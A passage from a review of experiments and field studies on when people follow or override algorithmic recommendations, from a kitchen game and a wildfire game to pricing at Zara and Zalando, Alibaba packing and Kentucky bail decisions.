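The naive tip was also part of the best plan, yet players who received it did worse than players with no tip. It concerned plating, which comes late in the game, and did not relieve the bottleneck in cooking. Players who received the algorithm's tip worked out the naive tip's rule on their own, but players who received the naive tip did not work out the algorithm's. A correct recommendation can therefore make people do worse if they do not know how to adapt their other decisions to it.

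The averages may be unreliable because almost half of the 1,965 people who started this version of the game did not finish or failed the study's checks. If a confusing tip made more people give up, the average for the remaining players would overstate that group's performance.

### Why people rejected the tip

The server takes 12 steps to cook a burger and the sous-chef takes 8, so giving the server a second burger to cook looks wasteful. Players had also just learned to keep the server away from cooking. The benefit comes later, when the sous-chef is free to help with plating.

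A player who added up the task times could have had a sensible reason for rejecting the tip. By those times alone, the fastest plan takes 27 steps if the server cooks once and 28 if the server cooks twice. The real minimum is 34, and Lee and Sinchaisri report that the best possible result with the server cooking once is 35. Something else in the game must therefore take time, and it reverses the order.

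The human tip looks like anchoring. In the best plan for the full kitchen, the server cooks no burgers. In the best plan without the chef, the server cooks two, and the players' favourite tip was in between. When players who had only managed the full kitchen were asked to imagine it without the chef, most recommended that the server not cook at all. But everyone in the main experiment began with the full kitchen, so there was no comparison group. Starting some players with two workers would show whether the earlier rounds caused the mistake.

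Lee and Sinchaisri analysed comments from the 247 people who received the algorithm's tip. Some treated it as a rule they had to follow, some as a hint to use the server more, and some as an experiment. Many ignored the tip at first. The most common complaints were that it made no sense, that it was hard to build into a plan, and that it led to bad results.

Some players gave up on the tip after a single bad round. One had the server cook twice straight away and needed 41 steps, then went back to having the server cook once and finished each remaining round in 38. Another ignored the tip for two rounds, taking 38 steps in each, then tried it and finished two rounds in 34. The game involves no chance, so a 41-step round proves that the player's plan as a whole was bad, but not that the tip was at fault.

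The bonuses may have discouraged players from experimenting. Players earned 75 cents for finishing a round in 34 steps, 15 cents for 37 or 38, and nothing for more. For a player who could reliably finish in 38, a failed attempt to find the best plan cost 15 cents, but finding it earned an extra 60 cents in every remaining round. Players who thought about one round at a time would have undervalued the attempt, just as people refuse a series of good bets when they judge each one separately. One player complained that using the tip had cost them bonuses.

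In a follow-up with 60 new players, those who later said that the tip had led to bad outcomes were less likely to have planned to use it from the second round onwards. The correlation was strongest in the third round, at −0.46. Planning to follow the tip was only weakly correlated with following it, at about 0.3 in the last two rounds, and the correlation was not significant in the first two. Some players who seemed to reject the tip may therefore have tried to follow it and failed. The sample was small, and players explained their reasons only after the game, when they knew how it had gone.

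Tips could be useful even to players who doubted them or did not plan to follow them. Of the players who at first thought the tip was probably flawed but planned to try it, 57% agreed that it had given them ideas they would not have had otherwise. Among those who had not planned to follow it, 47% agreed.

### Paying people to follow the tip

If people reject good advice because it looks wrong, an obvious remedy is to give them another reason to follow it. Bastani and colleagues tried this with 1,496 new players, all of whom received the algorithm's tip. Some also got extra pay for following it, some read that successful players had followed it, some got both, and some received a series of tips that led up to it gradually. These incentives applied only in the first two rounds without the chef. The changes in the last round, compared with the tip alone, were:

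| Addition to the tip | Change in adherence (percentage points) | Steps saved |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | +18 | 0.4 |
| Pay and social message | +13 | 0.01 |
| Social message | +8 | No significant change |
| Gradual introduction | No meaningful change | – |

People who had been paid to follow the tip mostly kept following it after the payments stopped. Bastani and colleagues conclude that following a tip more often does not necessarily improve results, because people also have to learn the rest of the plan.

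If the whole saving from pay alone came from the extra 18% of players who followed the tip, each of them saved about 2.2 steps, more than the algorithm had predicted for the average player. But the combined treatment raised adherence almost as much and saved no steps, so the experiment does not show how much reluctant followers gain.

Players were easier to persuade when the tip matched what they could see. In a separate experiment, 1,317 people managed the full kitchen for three rounds. The algorithm's tip was that the chef should never plate, a task the chef was obviously slow at. In the last round, 35% of those who received this tip reached the best possible result, compared with 24–29% in the other groups.

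### Limiting the choices at every step

Straitouri and colleagues removed the need for persuasion, since players of their wildfire game had to choose from the AI's list.

The game takes place on a forest map of 100 tiles. At each step the player puts out one burning tile, which saves its neighbours but not the tile itself. A fire left alone burns out after three steps. Until then, it has a 10–90% chance at each step of spreading to each healthy neighbour, depending on how many trees the neighbour has. If a tile has a 50% chance of catching fire from one burning neighbour, it has a 75% chance with two. The final score is the number of healthy tiles left.

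The AI had trained on 150,000 simulated games. At each step it estimated the return from putting out each burning tile, and the program rescaled these estimates so that the best tile scored 1 and the worst 0. The best tile was always available, and any other tile was available if

score + W ≥ 1 − ε

where ε (epsilon) sets how much freedom the player has, and W is a small random boost, usually below 0.02. Leaving the boost aside, suppose four tiles score 1, 0.95, 0.85 and 0. With ε at 0.1, the player can choose between the top two. With ε at 0.2 there are three to choose from, and with ε at 1 all four.

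The boost makes the setting easier to tune. Without it, a tile would suddenly appear on the list as ε passed a certain value. With it, the chance that the tile appears rises smoothly, and so the average result also changes smoothly. Games played at one setting therefore provide information about nearby settings. The search for the best setting works as follows:

1. Divide the range from 0 to 1 into two halves, and have people play a few games at the midpoint of each.
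2. Drop any part of the range whose midpoint did much worse than the best one.
3. Halve the parts that remain, and play more games at each new midpoint.
4. Repeat until the available games run out, and keep the best midpoint.

What counts as "much worse" depends on a limit, L, on how steeply the average result can change with ε. Straitouri and colleagues proved that such a limit exists, but with the values used in this game, it is too loose to be useful for comparing settings more than about 0.0001 apart. In practice they set L to 150. They ran the search on recorded results from 16,000 games, which 1,600 participants had played across a range of settings, rather than during live play. The search found the best setting with fewer games than a method that tests all settings equally. One example run still drew 30,000 results, more than the number of games played, so tuning a real system this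 way could require a lot of trial and error.

At the best setting, the gains were 29.65% over a free choice and 2.31% over the AI alone. These percentages presumably refer to tiles lost, since the reward is minus the number of tiles that catch fire. If people playing freely lost 40 tiles, people with the restricted list would lose about 28.1 and the AI alone would lose about 28.8. Letting the AI play alone would therefore have achieved about 94% of the improvement, and the players' choices added the rest.

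The advantage over the AI is the least certain finding, because Straitouri and colleagues picked the best setting after seeing the results, which tends to exaggerate its advantage. The difference from the AI was statistically significant for settings between 0.08 and 0.12. Earlier simulations, which used artificial players modelled on 30 volunteers, had already pointed to values below 0.3. This suggests that a small pilot can at least narrow the range of settings to test.

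The experiment does not measure any particular bias. Players with a free choice may have done badly because of loss aversion or a habit of attacking the nearest fire, but they may also have been new to a difficult game. A restricted list protects against mistakes from all of these causes, so the results do not show which were responsible.

Players also had no private information, because the AI saw the same map. In a hospital, the program might remove the best action from the list, and the doctor could not then choose it. Straitouri and colleagues call their game a toy and call for studies of other, real tasks. They also used the same ε in every state, although the best amount of freedom probably varies from state to state.

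Rescaling the scores also means that the list does not limit how much worse the outcome can be to a known amount, unlike the lists in Tang and colleagues' sepsis program, which are meant to. If three actions have returns of −20, −20.5 and −21, they score 1, 0.5 and 0. With ε at 0.1, the player then has no choice, although even the worst action returns only 1 less than the best. If the returns are −20, −22 and −60, the scores are 1, 0.95 and 0, and the player can choose an action that returns 2 less than the best.

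### Changing the wrong part of a plan

Players who stopped following the kitchen tip after one bad round may have blamed the wrong move. *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* describes an experiment on this kind of misplaced blame, in which two AI advisers share responsibility for a plan.

Each player commanded five aircraft in a naval battle lasting up to seven minutes. Once a minute, one adviser recommended how many aircraft to send to defend the player's carrier, and the other recommended how many to send to attack the enemy's. The player had 30 seconds to decide and could ignore both. An aircraft lasted at most two minutes after launch and could not fly again, so sending one too early could leave the carrier undefended later. Thirty video-game players took part, and the analysis covers 26 of them. Each played six games, with a final score after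 each.

The defence adviser tended to send several aircraft at once, as soon as enemies arrived. Players scored higher when they sent aircraft later and more gradually, so they needed to override this adviser on timing. The timing of the attack had less effect on the score.

After a bad game, many players left their defence as it was and changed the attack. Those who had attacked early often switched to attacking late, much more often than after a good game. A plausible reason is that they blamed the loss on too little defence and kept aircraft in reserve, without noticing that the defence had used its aircraft too soon. Very bad scores also led players towards more defensive strategies overall, but milder losses had no clear effect.

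Several features of the experiment weaken the claim that players misplaced the blame:

- The researchers inferred it from what players did. They had asked after every game whether each adviser had made a bad suggestion, but did not analyse the answers.
- Every player had two advisers and delayed results. Without a group that had one adviser or immediate results, the experiment cannot show that either feature caused the mistakes. The running score was also visible throughout, so the feedback was only partly delayed.
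- The difficulty of the game and the quality of the advisers changed from one game to the next. A player who kept the same defence after a loss might reasonably have expected different conditions.
- The best strategy was simply the one that had scored highest in these games. The researchers did not prove that it was the best possible.

The study describes defensive play as "loss-averse", but it did not measure whether players gave losses more weight than gains. Keeping aircraft in reserve after a heavy defeat can be sensible even for someone who only wants a higher score. The study also did not estimate how many points players lost by changing the attack instead of the defence.

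### Persuading people or limiting their choices

Designers who expect people to reject good advice can try to persuade them, as in the kitchen game, or remove the bad options, as in the wildfire game. The wildfire results look much better, but the games differ too much to compare directly. The kitchen players received one rule for a plan with twelve tasks, while the wildfire players received help at every step.

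That difference is probably a large part of why the restricted list worked. A kitchen player who accepted the tip still had to find the right order for all the other tasks, and one who had the server cook twice needed 48 steps in one round. Forcing everyone to follow the tip would not have solved this problem. The wildfire players did not have to combine the advice with a plan of their own, because the list changed to suit their last action. The changing list also avoids the harm from following only some of the advice.

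Another advantage of limiting choices is that people do not need to learn from their results. In the kitchen experiment, players followed the tip more as they discovered that it worked. The naval battle experiment suggests that people can fail to learn this way when a result depends on many earlier decisions. In a treatment that lasts months, a doctor might never see clear evidence that an odd-looking recommendation was right.

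The kitchen players, by contrast, learned something they could use without the algorithm. Those who received its tip increasingly discovered other parts of the best plan, such as having the server chop once, which no tip had mentioned. Straitouri and colleagues did not test whether players got better at fighting fires on their own, which would matter if the system failed.

The strongest reason to let people refuse is that the algorithm may be wrong. Suppose that removing options raises the return by 3 points in an ordinary case but lowers it by 27 when the person knows something the AI does not. Removing them then raises the average return only if people have such knowledge in fewer than 10% of cases. That share was zero in the wildfire game, but it could be well above 10% for some medical decisions, so a designer would have to estimate it before removing any options.

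Persuasion can weaken the same protection. The kitchen tip was right even though it looked wrong, but some advice that looks wrong is wrong, and doctors will have less reason to object to it if the hospital pays them to follow it. An explanation of why the server should cook twice might have persuaded players without this risk, since they could have checked the reasoning against what they saw in the kitchen. Lee and Sinchaisri suggest better explanations and examples of how other players went from bad early rounds to good ones, but they did not test either.

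A system could also combine the two approaches by fading out the weaker options but letting people choose one if they give a reason. People could then still act on private information, but some biased choices would get through. Neither the kitchen nor the wildfire experiment tested this, so it is unclear how many of the faded options people chose would be good.

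## Field evidence from systems in use

Players of the kitchen and wildfire games were new to the task and knew nothing relevant that the algorithm did not. People who use an algorithm at work often have long-standing habits and some knowledge that the algorithm lacks, so their overrides are harder to interpret. Most of the studies below come from companies, which could measure what the overrides gained or lost. In nearly all the studies, people received one recommendation per decision and could refuse it.

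### Clearance prices at Zara

The fashion chain Zara holds a clearance sale of 10 to 12 weeks at the end of each season. One manager per country decides every week how far to cut prices. Products of the same kind that share a price form a category. Under the company's rules, a category's price can never go back up, and two categories that reach the same price must keep the same price as each other for the rest of the sale. Each cut therefore changes both the stock left to sell and the prices that can be set later.

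*Believing in Analytics* (Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, 2023) studies what happened when Zara gave these managers a pricing algorithm. Under their baseline policy before the algorithm, the managers divided each category's stock by its current weekly sales to see when it would run out, and usually cut the price if that date fell after the end of the sale. They also cut prices to merge categories, which left them with fewer prices to set.

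Each week, the algorithm used new data to forecast demand and calculate the prices that would maximise revenue over the rest of the sale. Managers saw a recommended price for each category and a revenue forecast, which the program recalculated if they entered a different price.

The old method can conflict with this goal. Suppose a country has 100 jumpers left. At €20 it would sell 60 and take €1,200, and at €10 it would sell all 100 and take €1,000. A manager who wants to clear the stock cuts the price to €10 and loses €200 in revenue.

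In a 2008 pilot in two countries, the system raised clearance revenue by 5.8%. Managers' bonuses were proportional to revenue, so Zara expected them to follow the recommendations once it introduced the system elsewhere. In the winter sale of 2010, they often did not:

| Countries | Followed the recommendation | Set a lower price | Set a higher price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zara owns the stores | 61.0% | 22.6% | 16.4% |
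| Franchises | 46.4% | 38.5% | 15.1% |

In many of these overrides, the algorithm recommended no price change, but the manager cut the price. The median recommended cut was zero, and the managers' median cut was about 20%.

### Old habits or better information

Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca attribute the overrides largely to status quo bias, here an attachment to the old method. They also suggest a salience bias, or too much attention to whatever is most visible. The new screen still displayed stock and sales prominently, as the old weekly reports had.

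Their main evidence is that managers overrode more when stock was selling slowly. Each extra week that a category's stock would last raised the probability of an override by 0.9 percentage points in countries where Zara owned the stores and by 1.0 point in franchise countries. The overrides also became larger. This fits managers who still wanted to sell everything, but the effect is modest. Ten extra weeks of stock would raise the override rate in countries where Zara owned the stores from 39% to about 48%, so managers must have had other reasons too.

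Each extra category in a product group meant another price to set. It made an override 2.6 percentage points more likely in countries where Zara owned the stores, but 1.5 points less likely in franchise countries, where the evidence was weaker. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca suggest that overloaded franchise managers let the algorithm decide, while managers of Zara-owned stores went back to merging categories. When managers in both groups overrode the algorithm, they typically used one fewer category than it recommended.

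Managers may sometimes have known something the algorithm did not, but Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca think this was true in only a few instances. Their analysis allowed for differences between countries, product groups and weeks, and the managers' pay was aligned with the algorithm's goal. They acknowledge, however, that records like these cannot prove a particular bias. Slow sales could also mean that the algorithm's forecast was too optimistic, and a manager who noticed this would have a good reason to cut prices in the same categories where overrides were most common. The weekly forecast updates make this explanation less likely but don't rule it out.

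IESE Insight's *How to get managers to heed algorithm-based recommendations* reports that managers who more frequently overrode the algorithm's recommendations earned less revenue. That fits the pilot result, but countries differ in many other ways, and nobody randomly blocked overrides to measure what each one cost.

### Two changes to the screen

Zara then tried to draw managers' attention to revenue. From summer 2011, the screen showed clearance revenue to date as a share of what the initial stock would have earned at regular prices. From summer 2012, it also showed the manager's own figure for the same week and product group a year earlier.

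The first change had no measurable effect. After the second, adherence in franchise countries rose by about 9.5 percentage points relative to countries where Zara owned the stores. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca think managers could not make sense of the revenue figure without something to compare it with. Last year's result may also have become a new reference point, making low revenue feel like a loss, just as unsold stock did, but the study did not test for loss aversion.

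Zara changed every manager's screen at the same time, so the estimate relies on the own-store managers as a comparison group. Those managers had helped design the changes and may also have responded to them, in which case the true effect on franchises was larger than estimated. The franchise managers who had followed the algorithm least raised their adherence by 15.3 points, while those who had followed it most lowered theirs by 4.7. Some of this narrowing would probably have happened anyway, because managers with unusually high or low adherence in one period tend to be closer to average in the next.

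Revenue was generally higher in the winter sale of 2013 than in 2010, though other things had changed in three years. Average adherence was still below 70%.

*The Value of Auto-Replenishment* (2022) describes a field experiment in which an algorithm recommended to store managers when to reorder stock and how much. The managers kept postponing recommended orders, and ordered early when the algorithm recommended no order. Present bias could explain the delays but not the early orders.

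### Merchants who kept products on the shelf

A car-parts retailer measured the cost of overrides more directly. *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power to Override* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) analysed the retailer's trial of a tool that recommended removing certain products from certain stores. For each product, the company followed the tool in a random 15% of the stores and the merchant's decision in the rest. Merchants overrode 71.24% of the recommendations (quoted in Grand-Clément and Pauphilet).

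Merchants' overrides of the tool's recommendations reduced profitability by 5.77% overall. They raised it for products whose sales were still growing but lowered it for mature and declining ones. A growing product has a short sales history, so the tool has little data and a merchant's knowledge of the market may be more useful.

This result could reflect merchants' private information or a general reluctance to remove products, perhaps because of loss aversion or status quo bias. The tool only recommended removals, so every override kept a product on the shelf. A merchant who disliked removing anything would also have been right about many growing products and wrong about many declining ones. The trial shows where overrides helped, but not whether merchants could tell growing products from declining ones.

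### Changing the forecast instead of the decision

*Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, by Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele, reports the opposite average result from a large trial at a spare-parts chain. Here merchants could change the demand forecast that went into an inventory algorithm, and their changes raised profits by 4.92% compared with using the algorithm alone.

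Kesavan and colleagues also checked whether the merchants had useful information. If the algorithm's forecast is wrong by ε and the merchant changes it by η (eta), the variance of the new error is

var(ε + η) = var(ε) + var(η) + 2cov(ε, η)

The second term is the noise that the merchant adds. The covariance in the last term is negative when merchants tend to lower forecasts that are too high and raise forecasts that are too low. A change in the right direction is therefore not enough, because its benefit also has to outweigh the added noise. In this trial it did, as the two terms came to

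2,361.2 − 2 × 2,064.8 = −1,768.4

so the errors became less variable. Merchants could also have improved the forecasts by correcting an algorithm that was always too high or always too low. This would require no information about particular products, but their average change was only 0.32 units, too small to matter much.

Kesavan and colleagues attribute the remaining improvement to the merchants' private information. But merchants could have produced the same pattern by moderating extreme forecasts, which are often wrong in a predictable direction. The calculation therefore shows that the merchants added something useful, but not necessarily that they knew facts the algorithm lacked.

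The 20% of products with the highest gross margins accounted for 97% of the gain, and changes to some of the less valuable products reduced profits. Letting merchants change only the top 30% would have made the gain about 7% larger, although that cut-off was chosen after seeing the results. Kesavan and colleagues suggest that merchants were more motivated to get the valuable products right. As in the earlier trial, human judgment was particularly helpful for products with growing sales.

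The two trials' results may differ because the merchants could change different things. In the later trial, merchants supplied an estimate of demand, and the algorithm still decided how much to stock. A dislike of removing products would influence that estimate less than the stocking decision itself. However, neither trial compared the two arrangements, and the tasks differed in other ways.

Human changes to forecasts do not reliably improve them. In *Forecast value added in demand planning*, Goodwin and De Baets combined data on about 147,000 forecasts from six studies. Human changes typically improved the forecasts for just over half of the products. Raising a forecast was more likely to make it worse, while lowering it usually helped, especially when the change was large. This pattern suggests that many of the increases came from optimism, since there is no obvious reason why private information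 should be reliable only when it is bad news.

### Blocking price changes at Zalando

At the online fashion retailer Zalando, an algorithm sets each product's discount in each country, and the resulting price applies unless someone changes it. Category managers, who specialise in a part of the range such as men's outdoor sportswear, propose the changes. Their prices covered about 7% of daily price observations and 15% of revenue.

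Category managers could plausibly make both good and bad changes. They may notice a fashion trend before it appears in the data, and they choose which products to change. But they can only lower prices, and they have to propose the same discount for every country, while the algorithm can adapt to each one.

Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing*, ran two experiments that randomly blocked these changes. They first ranked each change by comparing the company's profit margin forecasts for the manager's price and the algorithm's. The first experiment covered 32,000 products in 12 countries and included only changes that were forecast to do poorly. The second covered 650,000 products in eight countries and included all kinds of changes.

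| Changes that the experiment blocked | Effect of blocking on profit |
|---|---|
| First experiment: poor predictions only | Rose |
| Second experiment: all changes | No significant effect |
| Second experiment: poor predictions | Rose, but not significantly |
| Second experiment: good predictions | Fell |

Blocking every change also reduced revenue, as expected, since the changes were all price cuts. The algorithm is meant to maximise profit while meeting a revenue target, so a company that is short of revenue might want to keep some cuts that don't raise profit.

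The ranking predicted profits even though it relied on the company's own forecasts, which leave out anything managers know that isn't in the data. This suggests that many of the worst changes were mistakes the company could have identified in advance. A retailer could block those changes and allow the rest without knowing why a manager made each one. But such a filter would also block changes by a manager who had correctly spotted a trend that the forecasts missed.

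Huelden and colleagues did not determine how much of the harm came from bias. They mention overconfidence and distrust of algorithms as possible causes, but setting a single discount for all countries also saves time. The average product category contains about 39,000 products, and a person with that many prices to watch could make poor choices without being biased.

### Pharmacists who raised prices

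A Chinese pharmacy chain tested the reverse change, from central pricing to human judgment. Headquarters had previously set all the prices with the help of quantitative tools. *Examining Behavioral Biases in Discretionary Pricing* analyses the chain's trial in ten stores, where managers could set the prices of 48 over-the-counter drugs for four months in 2018. They received an allowed range but no recommendation for each price.

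The managers made little use of their new freedom for the first two months. They then raised prices by an average of 5.7%, mainly on expensive drugs, and sales fell by 7.5% compared with similar drugs in the same stores. Together, these changes imply that revenue fell by about 2%. Managers who were experienced or had many competitors nearby did not lose significant revenue.

The proposed explanation is again salience. A manager can see immediately that a higher price brings in more per sale, but has to estimate how many customers will leave. The researchers tested this in laboratory experiments that asked participants to maximise revenue. Like the managers, participants tended to raise prices, and they raised them further when they had to click to see demand information. Everyone had the same goal and could get the same facts, so private information cannot explain that difference. The experiments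 show that salience can produce the managers' mistake, although the managers may also have had other reasons for raising prices.

Whether the price increases harmed the company depends on whether its goal was revenue or profit. Selling 7.5% fewer packs at a 5.7% higher price reduces revenue, on which the managers earned a commission. But it increases gross profit if the chain pays its suppliers more than about 30% of the original price.

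### Anticipating refusals at Alibaba

In the online retailer Alibaba's warehouses, workers get instructions from an algorithm on which box to use for each order and how to pack it. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription*, found that workers departed from these instructions for 5.8% of packages. This rate is far below the car-parts merchants' rate, perhaps because packers have less to gain from a better decision.

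Sun and colleagues distinguish two reasons for these departures. In "information deviations", the worker has a better solution than the algorithm. For example, the algorithm does not account for items that can be folded or squashed, so workers can sometimes use a smaller box. In "complexity deviations", the worker cannot or will not follow a complicated instruction, and may take a larger box to save effort.

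If a worker switches to a smaller box than the algorithm recommended and the order fits, the recommendation was wrong. A switch to a larger box is harder to interpret, because the worker may have wanted to save effort or may have had no other way to pack an awkward item properly.

Sun and colleagues then developed a new algorithm that predicts which packages workers are likely to move to a larger box and adjusts the instructions for those packages in advance. They randomly assigned orders to the old or the new algorithm. Among the targeted packages, workers switched to a larger box 23.8% of the time under the new algorithm, compared with 29.5% under the old one, and average packing time was 4.5% lower.

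The saving seems too large to come only from fewer switches. If it did, each avoided switch would have to save 79% of the average packing time (4.5/5.7). The new instructions probably also made packing easier for the many workers who would have followed the old ones. Under the old algorithm, workers kept to the recommended size or a smaller one for about 70% of the targeted packages.

This is a practical version of Grand-Clément and Pauphilet's idea that advice should account for how closely a person follows it, although here one package has little effect on the next. The new instructions may also sacrifice some efficiency in filling boxes, which was the original goal. A full measure of the benefit would subtract the cost of any extra cardboard and shipping space from the value of the time saved.

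### Bail recommendations as a default

In these companies, a recommendation usually came with new information, such as a forecast, but Albright studied one that added almost none. Judges setting bail in Kentucky could already hear from a court officer whether an algorithm rated the defendant's risk as low, moderate or high. From June 2011, a new law recommended release without money bail for everyone rated low or moderate risk. A judge who disagreed had to give a reason, but a few words such as "flight risk" were enough.

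Lenient decisions rose by about 50% for low- and moderate-risk defendants, who had a recommendation, compared with high-risk defendants, who had none. The recommendation should have changed nothing if judges had treated it purely as information about risk.

Some of that rise came from the law's other requirement, that judges consider the risk level. Albright estimated how often judges had already considered it by looking at cases near the border between low and moderate risk, where the level changes but the recommendation does not. They had apparently used the levels in about 80% of cases before the law. Adjusting for the other 20% gives the 30–40% effect for marginal cases mentioned earlier.

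Albright also looked at defendants with only minor charges and no risk factors. A judge would learn little from hearing that such a defendant was low-risk, yet lenient decisions in these cases still rose by about 15 percentage points.

The legislature's choice of cut-off mattered because it determined which bail decisions judges had to give a reason for. The risk score runs from 0 to 24 points, and the law recommended lenient bail for scores below 14. That covered 90% of cases, although judges had previously been lenient in only 32%. To match their existing practice, the law would have recommended lenient bail only for scores below 4. The same predictions could therefore have supported much stricter advice.

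This is strong evidence that a recommendation can change decisions without changing what people know about the case. The reason is less certain. Albright's explanation is that mistakes had less serious consequences, but judges may also have taken the law to mean that the state wanted fewer people to have to pay for their release. Judges who followed it for that reason would be pursuing a new goal, and respecting the legislature's wishes is not necessarily a bias.

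*Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* reports that judges were more willing to follow detention recommendations just before an election, but that pretrial misconduct changed little. The shift supports the idea that blame affects judges' decisions, and the extra adherence had little visible benefit for public safety.

Fear of blame does not always determine which recommendations people override. *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*, a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, describes bail judges who overrode 54% of recommendations to detain high-risk defendants but only 12% of recommendations to release low-risk ones. When judges could overrule the algorithm, 90% of them did worse than it did. The other 10% did better, and seemed more likely to use relevant private information and less likely to overreact to striking events. An average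 across all judges would hide this group, as an average across all products hides the helpful overrides at the car-parts retailer.

### What workplaces and laboratories can each measure

The clearest reason to study people at work is that they may have private information. The trials at the parts retailers and Zalando measured when such workers' judgment improves results, which the wildfire game could not do.

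Field studies can also follow people long enough to see habits form or persist. The pharmacy managers barely changed their prices for two months, so researchers running a one-hour experiment might have concluded that managers would not change them. At Zara, many managers were still overriding the algorithm several years after its introduction.

Laboratory studies can measure the loss and isolate its cause better than field studies can. Researchers knew the best possible result in the kitchen game, but the best possible prices for a clearance sale are unknown. None of these field studies randomly varied whether people saw a recommendation framed as a gain or a loss. The systems only forecast demand, optimised decisions or scored risk, and people might respond differently to a language model that can argue for its recommendation and answer objections.

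Companies could combine some of the advantages of experiments and field data by randomising what appears on the screen. If Zara had shown last year's revenue to a random half of its franchise managers, it could have measured how a new reference point affects experienced people with real money at stake. It could also have tracked each manager's prices to the end of the sale, to see whether following the recommendations more closely brought in more revenue.
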